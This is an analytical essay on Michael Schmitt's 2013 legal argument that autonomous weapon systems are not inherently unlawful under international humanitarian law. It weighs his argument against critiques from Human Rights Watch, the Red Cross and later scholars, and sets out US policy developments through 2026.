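# Michael N. Schmitt's legal argument that autonomous weapons are not inherently unlawful

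## Schmitt, the report he answered, and the weapons at issue

Michael N. Schmitt is a scholar of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. In November 2012, the advocacy group Human Rights Watch (2012) called on governments to ban autonomous weapon systems before any army had them. Once activated, these weapons can select and attack targets without further human action. Schmitt (2013) replied the following February in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. He argued that autonomy does not make a weapon illegal, that existing law already limits how armed forces may use autonomous weapons, and that a ban would come too early and might lead to more civilian deaths.

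Schmitt is a retired US Air Force judge advocate, or uniformed lawyer, who chaired the international law department at the US Naval War College when he wrote the 2013 article. He also directed the Tallinn Manual project, in which a group of experts worked out how existing law applies to cyber warfare. The article similarly applies existing law to autonomous weapons. His biography in the online law journal Just Security, *Michael Schmitt*, now lists him as professor of international law at the University of Reading, with further affiliations at New York University, Harvard and the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, and a former position at West Point, the US Army's academy. His Naval War College post has some bearing on the article because much of his evidence about what armed forces intend comes from the Defense Department, though he stated that the views were his alone.

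### "Losing Humanity" and the reply

Human Rights Watch wrote its 50-page report, *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*, with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. Its central charge was that fully autonomous weapons could not obey the rules that protect civilians. One such rule is distinction, the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. In passages Schmitt quotes, Human Rights Watch argued that machines could not tell soldiers from civilians, especially where fighters wear no uniform and a soldier has to judge a person's intentions. It added that an enemy could fool the sensors by hiding weapons. Another rule, proportionality, bans attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. Human Rights Watch held that nobody could program this weighing, because it takes human judgment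 as well as arithmetic. It also thought the weapons would violate military necessity, which permits only the force that a lawful military aim requires. And it said they might breach the Martens Clause, which protects people under the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience in cases that treaties do not cover.

The report's other arguments were less technical. Human Rights Watch argued that compassion sometimes stops a soldier from killing civilians, and that a dictator with robot troops would not have to worry about their turning on him. It also saw no fair and effective way to hold anyone responsible if a machine killed unlawfully, so the law would lose some of its power to deter. It hedged parts of the legal case, calling it an "initial evaluation" of weapons that "would appear" unable to comply, but made its recommendation without hedging.

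The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in April 2013 to press for a ban, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*. That November, 117 states agreed to hold an expert meeting on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which governments still discuss the subject in Geneva.

Schmitt's main complaint is that *Losing Humanity* conflates two separate legal questions, whether a weapon is unlawful per se (illegal whatever its target) and whether someone has used a lawful weapon unlawfully. He accepts that particular autonomous weapons could be unlawful per se, but argues that autonomy alone does not make them so, and that lawyers therefore have to judge each system separately. He also holds that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack (the duty to take all feasible steps to verify targets and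 reduce civilian harm) apply in full to the use of these weapons and are "sufficiently robust" to protect civilians. On his view, a ban would forbid weapons that existing law can already regulate, some of which might harm fewer civilians than the alternatives.

These claims require very different amounts of proof. Human Rights Watch had argued that fully autonomous weapons as a class could not comply with the law, and one plausible lawful use is enough to refute that. To show that the existing rules protect civilians well enough, Schmitt also needs to be right about how armed forces will behave and what the machines will be able to do. He is not quite consistent about how much he has settled. He opens his conclusion by stating that he has demonstrated that the systems are not unlawful per se, but two pages later he calls it premature to draw conclusions about their legality. The two statements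 are consistent only if the first is about the category and the second is about particular systems that nobody had yet built.

### Where the law comes from

Treaties bind the states that join them. The most important here are the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, the Geneva Conventions of 1949, and Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out most modern rules on attacks. Customary law binds states because they follow a rule in practice and accept it as law, whether or not a treaty contains it. Schmitt takes most of his rules from Additional Protocol I and most of his examples from the American armed forces. The United States is not a party to that treaty, so he has to show that the rules he uses are also customary law.

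Schmitt makes his case rule by rule. His authorities include a 2005 study of customary law by the International Committee of the Red Cross, several expert manuals and the US Navy's handbook for commanders. He acknowledges that the study and the manuals are not binding, and his name is on at least two of the manuals. Still, the Red Cross and the US Navy have little reason to err in the same direction, so a rule that both accept is probably customary law. He admits that customary law sometimes requires less than Additional Protocol I. Article 36 of the Protocol, for instance, obliges the treaty's parties to check the legality of a new weapon from the study and development stage onwards, while on his reading the United States only has to make sure a weapon is lawful before using it.

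None of the states that negotiated these treaties had autonomous weapons in mind. Schmitt answers by citing the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons for the principle that the law covers weapons invented after a rule took shape. Human Rights Watch built its own case on the same rules, so it could hardly object. Schmitt then uses the principle to argue against the ban, saying that customary law would already forbid the machines if they really could not comply. That is sound, but it does not make a treaty pointless. His own example of a weapon that custom outlaws is the biological weapon, which states went on to ban by treaty as well.

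### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Schmitt takes his definition of autonomous weapons from the US Defense Department. He matches the department's categories to those in *Losing Humanity*, which are based on the human's position relative to the "loop" of selecting and attacking a target.

| Category | What the human does | Human Rights Watch's term | Schmitt's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the target or kind of target, which the weapon then attacks | In the loop | "Fire and forget" missiles, which lock on to a target that the pilot has identified |
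| Human-supervised autonomous | Can override the system while it selects and attacks | On the loop | Aegis at sea, Patriot on land and Israel's Iron Dome, all of them defences against missiles or rockets |
| Fully autonomous | Programs and activates the system, and need do nothing more | Out of the loop | No lethal system in US service in 2013, but a decoy that flies a programmed route and jams radar |

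The department counts human-supervised systems as autonomous, which affects Schmitt's argument more than he acknowledges. He writes that no such weapons "have even left the drawing board", yet he also reports that American forces had operated Aegis and Patriot for many years. The remark can only be about fully autonomous lethal weapons, a forgivable slip because these were what Human Rights Watch wanted to ban. The broad definition makes it easy to show that autonomy is not illegal in itself, since hardly anyone thinks a Patriot battery is illegal, but it also makes it harder to call the whole category too new to regulate. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that later rewrote the department's policy, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have had autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. His example is the Phalanx, a ship's gun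 that can find and shoot down incoming missiles by algorithm. Schmitt mentions the same gun but sets it aside as an "automatic" defence.

The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is just as unclear. Horowitz describes a munition that flies to an area, switches on a seeker and compares what it sees with images of Russian tanks until it finds one to destroy. It is debatable whether a human has selected that target. On Schmitt's wording, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a category of target that an operator has picked, and here a human picked tanks. But nobody chose the particular tank, and Horowitz describes the weapon as operating autonomously after launch. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* points out that some systems also change category when they switch modes. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute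 CSIS, would widen the definition further to include software that picks targets for other weapons to strike.

### The facts Schmitt assumes

Before he turns to the law, Schmitt sets out to "debunk a number of myths". He dismisses "robot wars" as science fiction and expects autonomous weapons to work alongside soldiers. Humans, he writes, will set the criteria that a target must meet and the area where the system may operate. He says no country is contemplating a weapon that hunts down the enemy without such limits. He relies on the assumption that a person set these limits beforehand when he later argues that someone is always responsible for an attack and that a machine can hold its fire in case of doubt.

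Schmitt's evidence for this claim is mostly American: the Defense Department's policy, a 2012 study by its science advisers and a set of undated Pentagon talking points. According to the talking points, the United States had no plans for lethal autonomous weapons beyond supervised systems for local defence. These documents are evidence of American intentions at the time, but not of what "any other country" was contemplating. Schmitt himself expected fully autonomous weapons to reach the battlefield eventually.

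He is equally firm that robots will not "go rogue". He accepts that they may malfunction, as catapults did, and compares a faulty one to a missile that has lost its guidance. He does take seriously the danger that an enemy or a hacker might seize control of a system and turn it on friendly troops or civilians. The missile comparison fits a machine that breaks better than one that works as built but does something its operators did not foresee, which is closer to what critics now fear. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing*, published in 2026, cites "opacity and unpredictability" as problems and does not mention robot rebellion.

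### Directive 3000.09

Schmitt relies on Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Federation of American Scientists dates the directive to 21 November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch released its report, and gives its stated aim as reducing failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". A former Pentagon official, writing in War on the Rocks, calls it the world's first policy on autonomous weapons. Its central requirement is that weapons be designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever they use force.

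The 2012 text, which Schmitt quotes at length, sorts weapons by how much scrutiny they need. Semi-autonomous weapons may use lethal force, but those aboard unmanned craft must not select new targets if they lose contact with their operators. Human-supervised systems may select targets other than people to defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. Fully autonomous systems may use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. Three of the department's most senior officials must approve anything outside these limits before development and again before fielding, with a legal review each time.

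The directive therefore bans nothing, though a Lawfare analysis describes the contrary belief as widespread, even inside the department. The former official attributes the January 2023 rewrite partly to that misunderstanding and partly to the war in Ukraine, where jamming had cut remotely piloted aircraft off from their pilots. The department's own notice, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), described the directive's core as unchanged. The 2023 text, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires an approved weapon to go back for senior review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

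Schmitt cites the directive as a sign that states care about the humanitarian side of these weapons, but it is a policy that the US government can rewrite. His legal argument would be unaffected, because treaties and customary law bind the armed forces whatever the Pentagon's internal rules are. Horowitz makes a similar point: the directive governs how the department develops and fields weapons, while the duty to keep humans answerable for each use of force comes from elsewhere in the law. But Schmitt could no longer draw the same reassurance from American practice, which is changing in 2026.

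Human Rights Watch reported early in the year that a January memo on military AI had "apparently" removed the human-judgment requirement. That seems doubtful, because the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), published in May, still treats the requirement as the foundation of the US position in Geneva. US delegates there have rejected the term "human control" and defend a standard that varies with the weapon and the mission. On 5 June, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a yearly review after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline fell on about 3 September, and any version issued under the order replaces the 2023 wording described above. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what would protect troops and allies if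 a quick revision cut testing short or weakened human judgment.

Congress may limit the Pentagon's discretion over these weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the human-judgment standard and the directive's review process into law and set up a register of failures and "unintended behavior". In the same draft, the committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

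Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the review works. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons have gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In October a congressional watchdog found that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's guidelines on responsible AI, according to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Those guidelines are separate from the directive, but the finding is a reason not to assume that the department follows its written policies.

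The talking points that Schmitt cited in 2013 are now out of date. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it is to reach its first working capability by 1 October 2027. The command will cover all kinds of unmanned systems, including remotely piloted drones, which are not autonomous weapons under the directive's definition.

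## Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses of lawful weapons

Schmitt separates the rules that make some weapons unlawful per se from the rules on attacks, which apply whatever the weapon. In one of his examples, a soldier who shoots a civilian with a rifle breaks the law, but the rifle remains a lawful weapon. In another, a biological weapon is unlawful even if the attacker aims it only at enemy troops. A few months later, Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher published a longer version of the argument, *Out of the Loop* (2013). It adds that a weapon must satisfy both sets of rules before anyone may lawfully use it.

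Hardly anyone disputes the distinction between unlawful weapons and unlawful uses of lawful weapons. According to Schmitt, a critic would have to show that autonomous weapons break one of three general rules on weapons to prove them unlawful per se.

### Unnecessary suffering

Article 35(2) of Additional Protocol I bans weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, meaning harm that serves no military purpose. The rule goes back to the Hague Convention of 1899, and Schmitt considers it customary law, so it binds the United States as well. It protects combatants, since other rules already forbid attacks on civilians.

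This rule concerns what a weapon does to a person's body, so autonomy has little to do with it. A bullet does the same damage whether a soldier or a computer chose the target. Schmitt gives the example of an autonomous platform carrying bombs whose fragments are hard for doctors to find in a wound. The bombs would make that system unlawful, and they would be just as unlawful on a piloted aircraft. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes the same view in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), which has the same main title as Schmitt's article. Critics who think it is degrading for a machine to kill a person usually argue from the Martens Clause instead.

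### Weapons that cannot be aimed

Article 51(4)(b), which matters more to the dispute, covers weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target. In reply to Human Rights Watch's charge that machines could not tell soldiers from civilians, Schmitt points to the SCUD missiles that Iraq fired in the Gulf War of 1990–91. They were too inaccurate to hit any particular military target in a city, so launching them at cities was unlawful, even though the cities contained such targets. But Iraq could have fired them at troops in open desert, and some did hit very large military installations without seriously endangering civilians. Schmitt concludes that the SCUD was a lawful weapon that Iraq used unlawfully.

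He then applies the same reasoning to a machine that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier. An army could lawfully use it against a tank formation in a remote desert, or a navy could use it on the high seas far from shipping routes, because no civilians would be there to harm. Using it on a road that carries both military and civilian traffic would be illegal.

This works because the duty of distinction falls on people. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes it as a demand on combatants to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. A commander who knows that an area holds only enemy tanks has already made that distinction, so the machine does not have to. The desert case is also close to actual practice, since the Red Cross reports that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians.

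However, Schmitt requires that the machine's range or programming keep it in the desert, away from civilians, and he accepts time limits as another way to do this. Schmitt and Thurnher go a little further and say that such a weapon must "arguably" be capable of operating under a time limit, because few places are always empty of civilians. A machine that cannot distinguish civilians from military targets, and has no limit on where or how long it operates, would therefore probably be unlawful per se.

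Schmitt adds a condition that makes the rule stricter than the desert case suggests. A weapon is unlawful if it would be indiscriminate in every setting it is intended for. For example, an anti-personnel system designed for cities, where civilians and fighters mix, is unlawful per se if it cannot tell them apart, even if it would be harmless to civilians in a desert. Without this condition, almost any weapon would pass, because it could be used somewhere without civilians.

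But the state that builds or buys a weapon also decides what it is for. Two armies could buy the same machine, one for desert warfare and one for cities, and only the second would be acquiring an unlawful weapon. If the first army later sent its machines into a town, Schmitt would say that the attack was unlawful, as with the SCUDs. That is a good legal answer, but it applies only after someone has misused the weapon.

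Schmitt writes in a footnote that many of the bombs dropped from high altitude in the Second World War would count as indiscriminate today, because weapons have become more accurate. This is harder to reconcile with the desert case, since an air force could also have dropped those bombs on tanks in an empty desert. Perhaps he means bombs intended for targets in cities. If not, one possible lawful use is not always enough to make a weapon lawful. Either way, he accepts that the standard gets stricter as technology improves, so a crude autonomous weapon that is lawful now might not be later.

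The Red Cross holds that a weapon must be capable of lawful use in *all* the normal or expected circumstances of its use, whereas Schmitt's wording requires only one. Suppose an army wants a munition for both open country and towns, and the munition cannot recognise civilians. Read literally, Schmitt's test would permit it because it could be used lawfully in open country. The Red Cross would reject it unless the army gave up using it in towns. Article 36, on weapons reviews, gives the Red Cross some support because it requires states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances", but it does not define an indiscriminate weapon. Schmitt's main point holds even under the stricter test, because a weapon built for the desert and restricted to it passes both.

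Schmitt also thought Human Rights Watch was wrong about the technology. Sensors could already measure an object's shape, speed and material, detect its sounds and radio signals, and watch it for a long time before an attack. He added that fighters have posed as civilians for centuries, and that pilots routinely fire at targets they cannot see, without anyone calling their weapons unlawful per se. Unlike the desert case, the city case depends on these points. Human Rights Watch has since softened its wording, writing in 2026 that autonomous weapons "would struggle" to distinguish civilians from combatants, a claim about performance that leaves room for improvement.

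### Effects that nobody can control

Article 51(4)(c) covers weapons that can hit the right target but then cause harm that nobody can contain. The standard example is a disease that infects enemy soldiers and then spreads. An autonomous aircraft carrying such a disease would be unlawful because of the disease. Schmitt's other example is an autonomous weapon that searches for computer networks shared by soldiers and civilians, then attacks them with malware likely to spread into civilian systems. The rule would apply to this weapon only if the malware caused injury or physical damage.

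Schmitt attributes the unlawfulness of both the disease and the malware to the payload, and concludes that an autonomous weapon is very unlikely to be unlawful per se. This explanation fits the malware less well, because a program that spreads by itself may also be choosing its targets by itself, which makes it difficult to separate the payload from the autonomy.

### Weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict

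The strongest objection to Schmitt's premise concerns weapons that their users do not understand. In *ICRC Position on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published in May 2021, the Red Cross recommended a treaty ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, "notably because of their indiscriminate effects". It defined them as systems whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Peter Maurer, then the organisation's president, told governments that new rules should clarify existing law and add to it.

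The Red Cross argued in 2025 that to direct an autonomous weapon lawfully, the user has to know in advance what kinds of thing will set it off, because the user does not choose the particular target or the exact time and place of the strike. If the software is too opaque for anyone to know this, using the weapon amounts to "blind firing". The user can neither aim it nor limit its effects, so it breaks both rules on indiscriminate weapons. The Red Cross is most worried about systems that go on learning after launch and about complex swarms, whose members may together behave in ways nobody designed. It concludes that such machine-learning systems would probably be indiscriminate by nature.

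Schmitt could accept all of this and still hold that autonomy is not unlawful in itself. He always allowed that particular systems might be unlawful per se. But an autonomous weapon can be fairly predictable, as is a ship's gun that shoots down missiles by fixed rules. The Red Cross does not claim that existing law bans every autonomous weapon either. It wants a treaty to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest.

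The objection is stronger against his estimate that unlawful systems will be rare. Schmitt and Thurnher expected future weapons to "adapt and learn" from their surroundings, the feature that troubles the Red Cross, but they did not ask whether it might make a weapon indiscriminate. They did note that the longer a machine operates after a human last programmed it, the greater the risk of results the commander did not anticipate. But they treated this as a question about use, because the risk might make a particular launch unreasonable.

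The desert case offers a partial defence. Schmitt considered a SCUD lawful where every likely point of impact was free of civilians, even though nobody could say exactly where it would land. An unpredictable machine might likewise be lawful if it lacked the fuel to leave an area empty of civilians. The defence fails if the boundary is set by software that the machine's learning could alter. A learning system's errors are also harder to predict than a missile's. An army can measure a missile's scatter on a test range and expect much the same in war, but a learning system that did well in trials may behave differently in a new place. The Red Cross is probably right about such systems when nothing outside the software confines them.

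### What a weapons review can catch

Schmitt holds that every state must review a new weapon before using it. Under the US Air Force instructions he quotes, the reviewer considers whether a specific rule bans or restricts the weapon. If there is no outright ban, the reviewer considers whether the weapon is calculated to cause superfluous injury and whether it can be directed at a specific military target. Any significant modification requires another review.

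Schmitt agrees with leaving proportionality and precautions in attack off the list, because both depend on the facts of a particular attack, such as how many civilians are nearby and what the attacker stands to gain, which a reviewer cannot know in advance. He makes an exception for a weapon that is bound to cause a predictable amount of civilian harm, such as malware written for one particular attack. Otherwise the reviewer considers only the weapon's intended use. According to a committee report from the conference that drafted Article 36, states do not have to foresee every possible misuse.

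Tactics can also go unreviewed. Schmitt imagines a force that besieges a populated area by having several autonomous weapons attack every vehicle going in or out. Legally, this is a method of warfare rather than a weapon. Parties to Additional Protocol I must review new methods as well as new weapons, but states and experts do not agree that customary law requires other states to review methods. The United States, which is not a party, is therefore arguably free to review the weapons without reviewing the siege tactic, although Schmitt advises states to review both.

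Schmitt concedes that legal reviews will probably not hold back the development of autonomous weapons as a class. This follows from his argument, since reviewers will seldom find the defects they look for if autonomy does not cause them. But it also means that reviews offer little reassurance to people who fear these weapons. Under Schmitt's test, approval means only that a weapon has some lawful use. The commander must still apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions to decide whether launching it near a particular village is lawful. His claim that existing law protects civilians well enough therefore depends almost entirely on those rules.

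The Red Cross argues that a rigorous weapons review should already lead states to impose many of the limits it wants in a treaty, because a reviewer cannot approve a weapon without understanding how it will behave in normal use. If a weapon's software changes in a way that affects how it selects targets, the state has to review it again. Schmitt and Thurnher agreed that lawyers would need engineers' help to judge reliability and testing, but did not think this made the reviews different in kind from those of other complicated weapons. They may be right about software that stays the same after approval, but if software keeps learning in the field, its approval could go out of date without anyone noticing. Each state also reviews its own weapons, and states disagree about what the law requires of autonomous ones, which is one reason the Red Cross does not regard reviews as a substitute for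 a treaty.

### The Martens Clause

Schmitt reads the Martens Clause, which appeals to humanity and public conscience, as only a failsafe for gaps in the law. Treaties already restrict incendiary weapons, mines and cluster munitions, including any that an autonomous system might carry, and Additional Protocol I adds general rules for all weapons. He therefore thinks it extremely unlikely that a weapon could comply with the rest of the law but be illegal under the clause alone. Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross had both said that weapons reviews should take the clause into account, but Schmitt replies that it is not an overarching principle to be considered in every case.

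Human Rights Watch made its fullest case for a broader reading of the clause five years later, in *Heed the Call* (2018). The report argues that existing law covers autonomous weapons "only in general terms", and that the clause applies wherever no treaty deals with a problem specifically. It quotes the US military tribunal at Nuremberg, which said that the clause applies when "specific provisions" do not cover "specific cases". It also objects to lawyers who treat the clause as a mere reminder that customary law still applies, because the words about humanity and conscience would then add nothing.

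On humanity, the report argues that a machine feels no compassion and cannot understand the value of a human life, so it treats the people it kills as objects. Its evidence on public conscience includes a 2013 survey in which 55 per cent of Americans, and 73 per cent of those on active military duty, opposed the trend towards using such weapons. Human Rights Watch also rejects limiting where the weapons can be used, because this would neither respect the dignity of combatants nor keep the weapons away from forces with little regard for human life. If the clause protects dignity, it also covers the soldiers in the tanks, which challenges the desert case's assumption that only civilians need protection from the machine's shortcomings.

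Schmitt's position is easier to defend as a reading of the law. Both sides accept that the general rules apply to weapons invented later, and it is awkward to say that a weapon is subject to those rules but not covered by the law. On Human Rights Watch's reading, almost every new weapon would count as a gap in the law. Schmitt's reading, however, gives the Martens Clause little effect, although he quotes the International Court of Justice calling it an effective response to rapid changes in military technology. Human Rights Watch admits that experts disagree about the clause's legal force, but says it at least gives states moral factors to consider. Those factors are a reason to negotiate a new treaty, but they do not show that the weapons are already illegal.

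### The claim that custom already forbids them

Customary law develops from what states do, and states already use some autonomous weapons. In *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015), the law professor Rebecca Crootof, who doubted that a ban could succeed, argued that armed forces had been using such systems with little criticism, which undermines the claim that they are inherently unlawful. She thus reached Schmitt's conclusion from state practice rather than from a hypothetical case set in a desert.

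Michael Dorf of Cornell Law School came closer to the opposite view in 2026, after the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. According to the summary of his column *What the Impasse Between the Defense Department and Anthropic Implies*, deploying autonomous weapons may already violate customary law. He explained in a companion post, Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026), that using the weapons "under current conditions" would do so little to minimise civilian casualties that it would probably be illegal. He noted that large language models, the kind of AI Anthropic makes, still invent facts, and argued that the fair comparison is with remotely piloted drones, which already keep soldiers out of danger.

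Dorf's argument is mainly about use. The duty to minimise civilian casualties belongs to the rules on precautions in attack, and Schmitt agrees that an attacker must not choose an autonomous weapon if another available weapon would achieve the same result with less risk to civilians. Dorf's argument also depends on the current state of the technology. He has no strong view on what should happen if machines come to make fewer mistakes than people, whereas a weapon that is unlawful per se would stay unlawful however accurately it was aimed. Dorf could be right about most attacks an army might plan today without contradicting Schmitt's premise.

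The difference between weapon and use mattered in practice in the dispute Dorf wrote about. The Pentagon wanted a contract allowing "any lawful purpose", and Anthropic wanted explicit exceptions. If Schmitt is right, the Pentagon's wording rules out unlawful attacks but not autonomous weapons as a class, and the Pentagon would be the first to judge which attacks are unlawful. Dorf thought Anthropic was right not to trust it with that judgment. According to Human Rights Watch, Anthropic's competitor OpenAI agreed to "any lawful use".

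## Whether autonomous attacks can meet the rules that protect civilians

Schmitt admits that armies often use lawful weapons unlawfully, so he examines whether an armed force could follow the rules on attacks while using a machine that picks its own targets.

### Doubt about who is a civilian

Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Schmitt says lawyers generally regard this as customary law, but he thinks doubt rules out an attack only if it would make a reasonable attacker hesitate in the same circumstances. That attacker may consider the risk to friendly forces, the value of the target and the chance of a later opportunity, so more doubt is acceptable in the middle of a battle than in a quiet area.

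Someone has to turn this standard into a number before a machine can use it. Schmitt suggests that software could use sensor data to calculate the likelihood that a person is a lawful target. Signs that the person is a child would lower that likelihood sharply, and a rifle or a missile launch would raise it. Humans would set the level of doubt at which the weapon must hold its fire, based on where they planned to use it. If they set that level too high, the attack would be indiscriminate. Schmitt expects this to be "highly challenging" and leaves the engineering to others.

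Schmitt does not say what error rate would make an autonomous weapon indiscriminate. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, asks whether the threshold should be 50 or 70 per cent and finds no agreement among states. Soldiers have never had a numerical threshold either, but unlike autonomous weapons, they do not have to be programmed.

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2023) disputes Human Rights Watch's argument that telling civilians from fighters means reading their intentions. He argues that the law depends mostly on what an attacker can see. Soldiers in uniform are lawful targets whatever they are thinking. A soldier surrenders by raising his hands or waving a white flag, and one who wants to surrender but gives no sign of it remains a target. Civilians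 lose their protection while they fire at troops or carry ammunition to the front line, whatever their motives.

Heller partly concedes one case from *Losing Humanity*, in which a frightened mother runs after two children playing with toy guns near a soldier. He accepts that a human would understand the scene better than a machine if the guns look real and the mother shouts nothing that explains the game.

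In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Nathan Wood of Hamburg University of Technology argues that the difficulty of identifying lawful targets depends on the kind of war. Between regular armies, most autonomous weapons attack equipment, and recognising a tank or a warship is fairly simple. In a civil war, fighters and armed civilians may look the same, so an attacker, human or machine, often has to wait until someone visibly joins the fighting. A weapon programmed to wait would miss many lookouts and people who direct mortar fire by phone.

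Machines may have an advantage here because, as Heller points out, they have no instinct for self-preservation and can wait. If protecting its own forces is one reason an attacker may tolerate doubt, as Schmitt says, an attacker with no crew at risk has less excuse for shooting early. The doubt setting for an unmanned weapon should therefore often be stricter than the standard for a soldier, though Schmitt does not draw this conclusion.

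How well machines recognise things is less certain. Heller cites a Chinese company's software that sorted photos of consumer goods with 94.78 per cent accuracy, and a scanner said to recognise some types of weapon with nearly 95 per cent certainty. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, traced the scanner's figure to a promotional video for a product meant for places like shopping malls and hotels. Heller took both figures from a 2020 article by Elliot Winter, which Wood also cites for his claim that machines can already recognise uniforms, so the articles offer less independent evidence than their number suggests.

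Even if a weapon really were 95 per cent accurate, many of the people it flagged could be unarmed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it scans 2,000 people, of whom 100 carry rifles, and classifies 95 per cent of each group correctly. It will flag 95 of the armed people and 95 of the 1,900 unarmed people, so half of those it flags will be unarmed. To set the doubt level properly, the programmers need to know roughly how many armed people are in the area, and that number can change from one street to the next.

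### Proportionality and the tank

Proportionality involves an estimate of civilian harm and a judgement of military advantage. Schmitt thinks software can make the estimate. Armed forces already use a procedure for it that accounts for factors including the weapon's precision and blast, the likelihood that civilians are in nearby buildings, and what the buildings are made of. Since this procedure relies heavily on algorithms, he expects a machine to carry it out about as well as armed forces do now. But the procedure only determines how senior an officer must approve the attack, not whether the harm would be excessive.

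How much civilian harm an attack may cause depends on what the attack would gain, which varies with the state of the war. Destroying a command post early on is worth more than destroying it when the enemy is close to defeat, and a tank that is firing on friendly troops matters more than one far behind the lines. In 2013 Schmitt thought machines were unlikely to judge this well in the near future. He proposed that humans make the judgement beforehand by setting a limit on civilian harm for each kind of target.

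Schmitt illustrates this with a tank and calls the limit "X". The numbers below are invented. Suppose a commander decides that destroying one tank justifies at most two expected civilian deaths, and approves rules by which the software may change that limit.

| What the weapon finds | Limit for each tank | Expected civilian deaths | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single tank near a farmhouse | 2 | 3 | Holds fire |
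| A tank in a concentration of tanks | 4 | 3 | May attack |
| A single tank driving away from the front | 1 | 2 | Holds fire |

Schmitt wants the starting limit to be very conservative. He considers it reasonable to raise the limit when tanks are concentrated, because tanks are more dangerous together, which makes each one more valuable to destroy. He says only that the system could "adjust" the limit for a tank's direction of travel, but lowering it for a tank leaving the front fits the rest of his reasoning. If the weapon cannot identify someone, it must also count that person as a civilian.

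Under this scheme, a machine applies a proportionality judgement that humans have already made, which answers Human Rights Watch's claim that nobody could program a machine to make one. But the humans have to foresee a great deal. For example, a tank driving away from the front may be retreating, or it may be going to attack somewhere else, in which case the limit should perhaps be higher. Schmitt requires that operators be able to change the limits as the fighting develops, which they cannot do if they lose contact with the weapon.

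A cap on civilian deaths per target also does little to limit the total. A weapon with a cap of four could destroy ten tanks in a concentration, with three expected deaths each time, and kill 30 civilians without exceeding its cap. Schmitt's view addresses this problem, because he holds that a person breaks the proportionality rule by launching a weapon into a situation where its attacks are likely to cause excessive harm. But compliance then depends mostly on the commander's forecast at launch.

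*The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* is more optimistic and expects AI to make some of the vaguer parts of targeting law more objective. A written limit is easier to examine afterwards than an officer's instinct, but Schmitt admits that choosing the limit is still a "very subjective endeavour". He argues that the law requires commanders to be reasonable and does not require people or machines to be perfect. AI has advanced a great deal since 2013, and a current model could easily produce a figure for military advantage, but a commander would still need good grounds for relying on that figure.

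Schmitt also points out that the proportionality test concerns the harm an attacker reasonably expects, not the harm that results, which he says is often misunderstood. If an attacker reasonably expects five civilian deaths and the strike causes fifteen, the attack was proportionate as long as five deaths were not excessive. The quality of the forecast is therefore decisive for autonomous weapons. One underestimate may be bad luck, but if an army's software repeatedly predicts five deaths and the strikes cause fifteen, the army can no longer reasonably expect only five.

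### The choice of weapon

Schmitt finds it odd that *Losing Humanity* does not examine the precautions in attack set out in Article 57. For example, attackers may have to send a surveillance drone before they launch the autonomous weapon if the drone could narrow down where the enemy is. When two targets are equally useful, they must also choose the one that puts civilians at less risk, which could mean cutting a power line instead of bombing a substation.

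For Schmitt, the key to the whole controversy is the rule against using an autonomous weapon when an available alternative would do the same job with less expected harm to civilians. This rule goes further than proportionality, because an attack on a tank that is likely to kill two civilians may be proportionate and still be illegal if a remotely piloted drone could have destroyed the tank without killing any. As long as autonomous weapons are likely to harm more civilians than the alternatives, the rule should keep them out of many places where civilians live.

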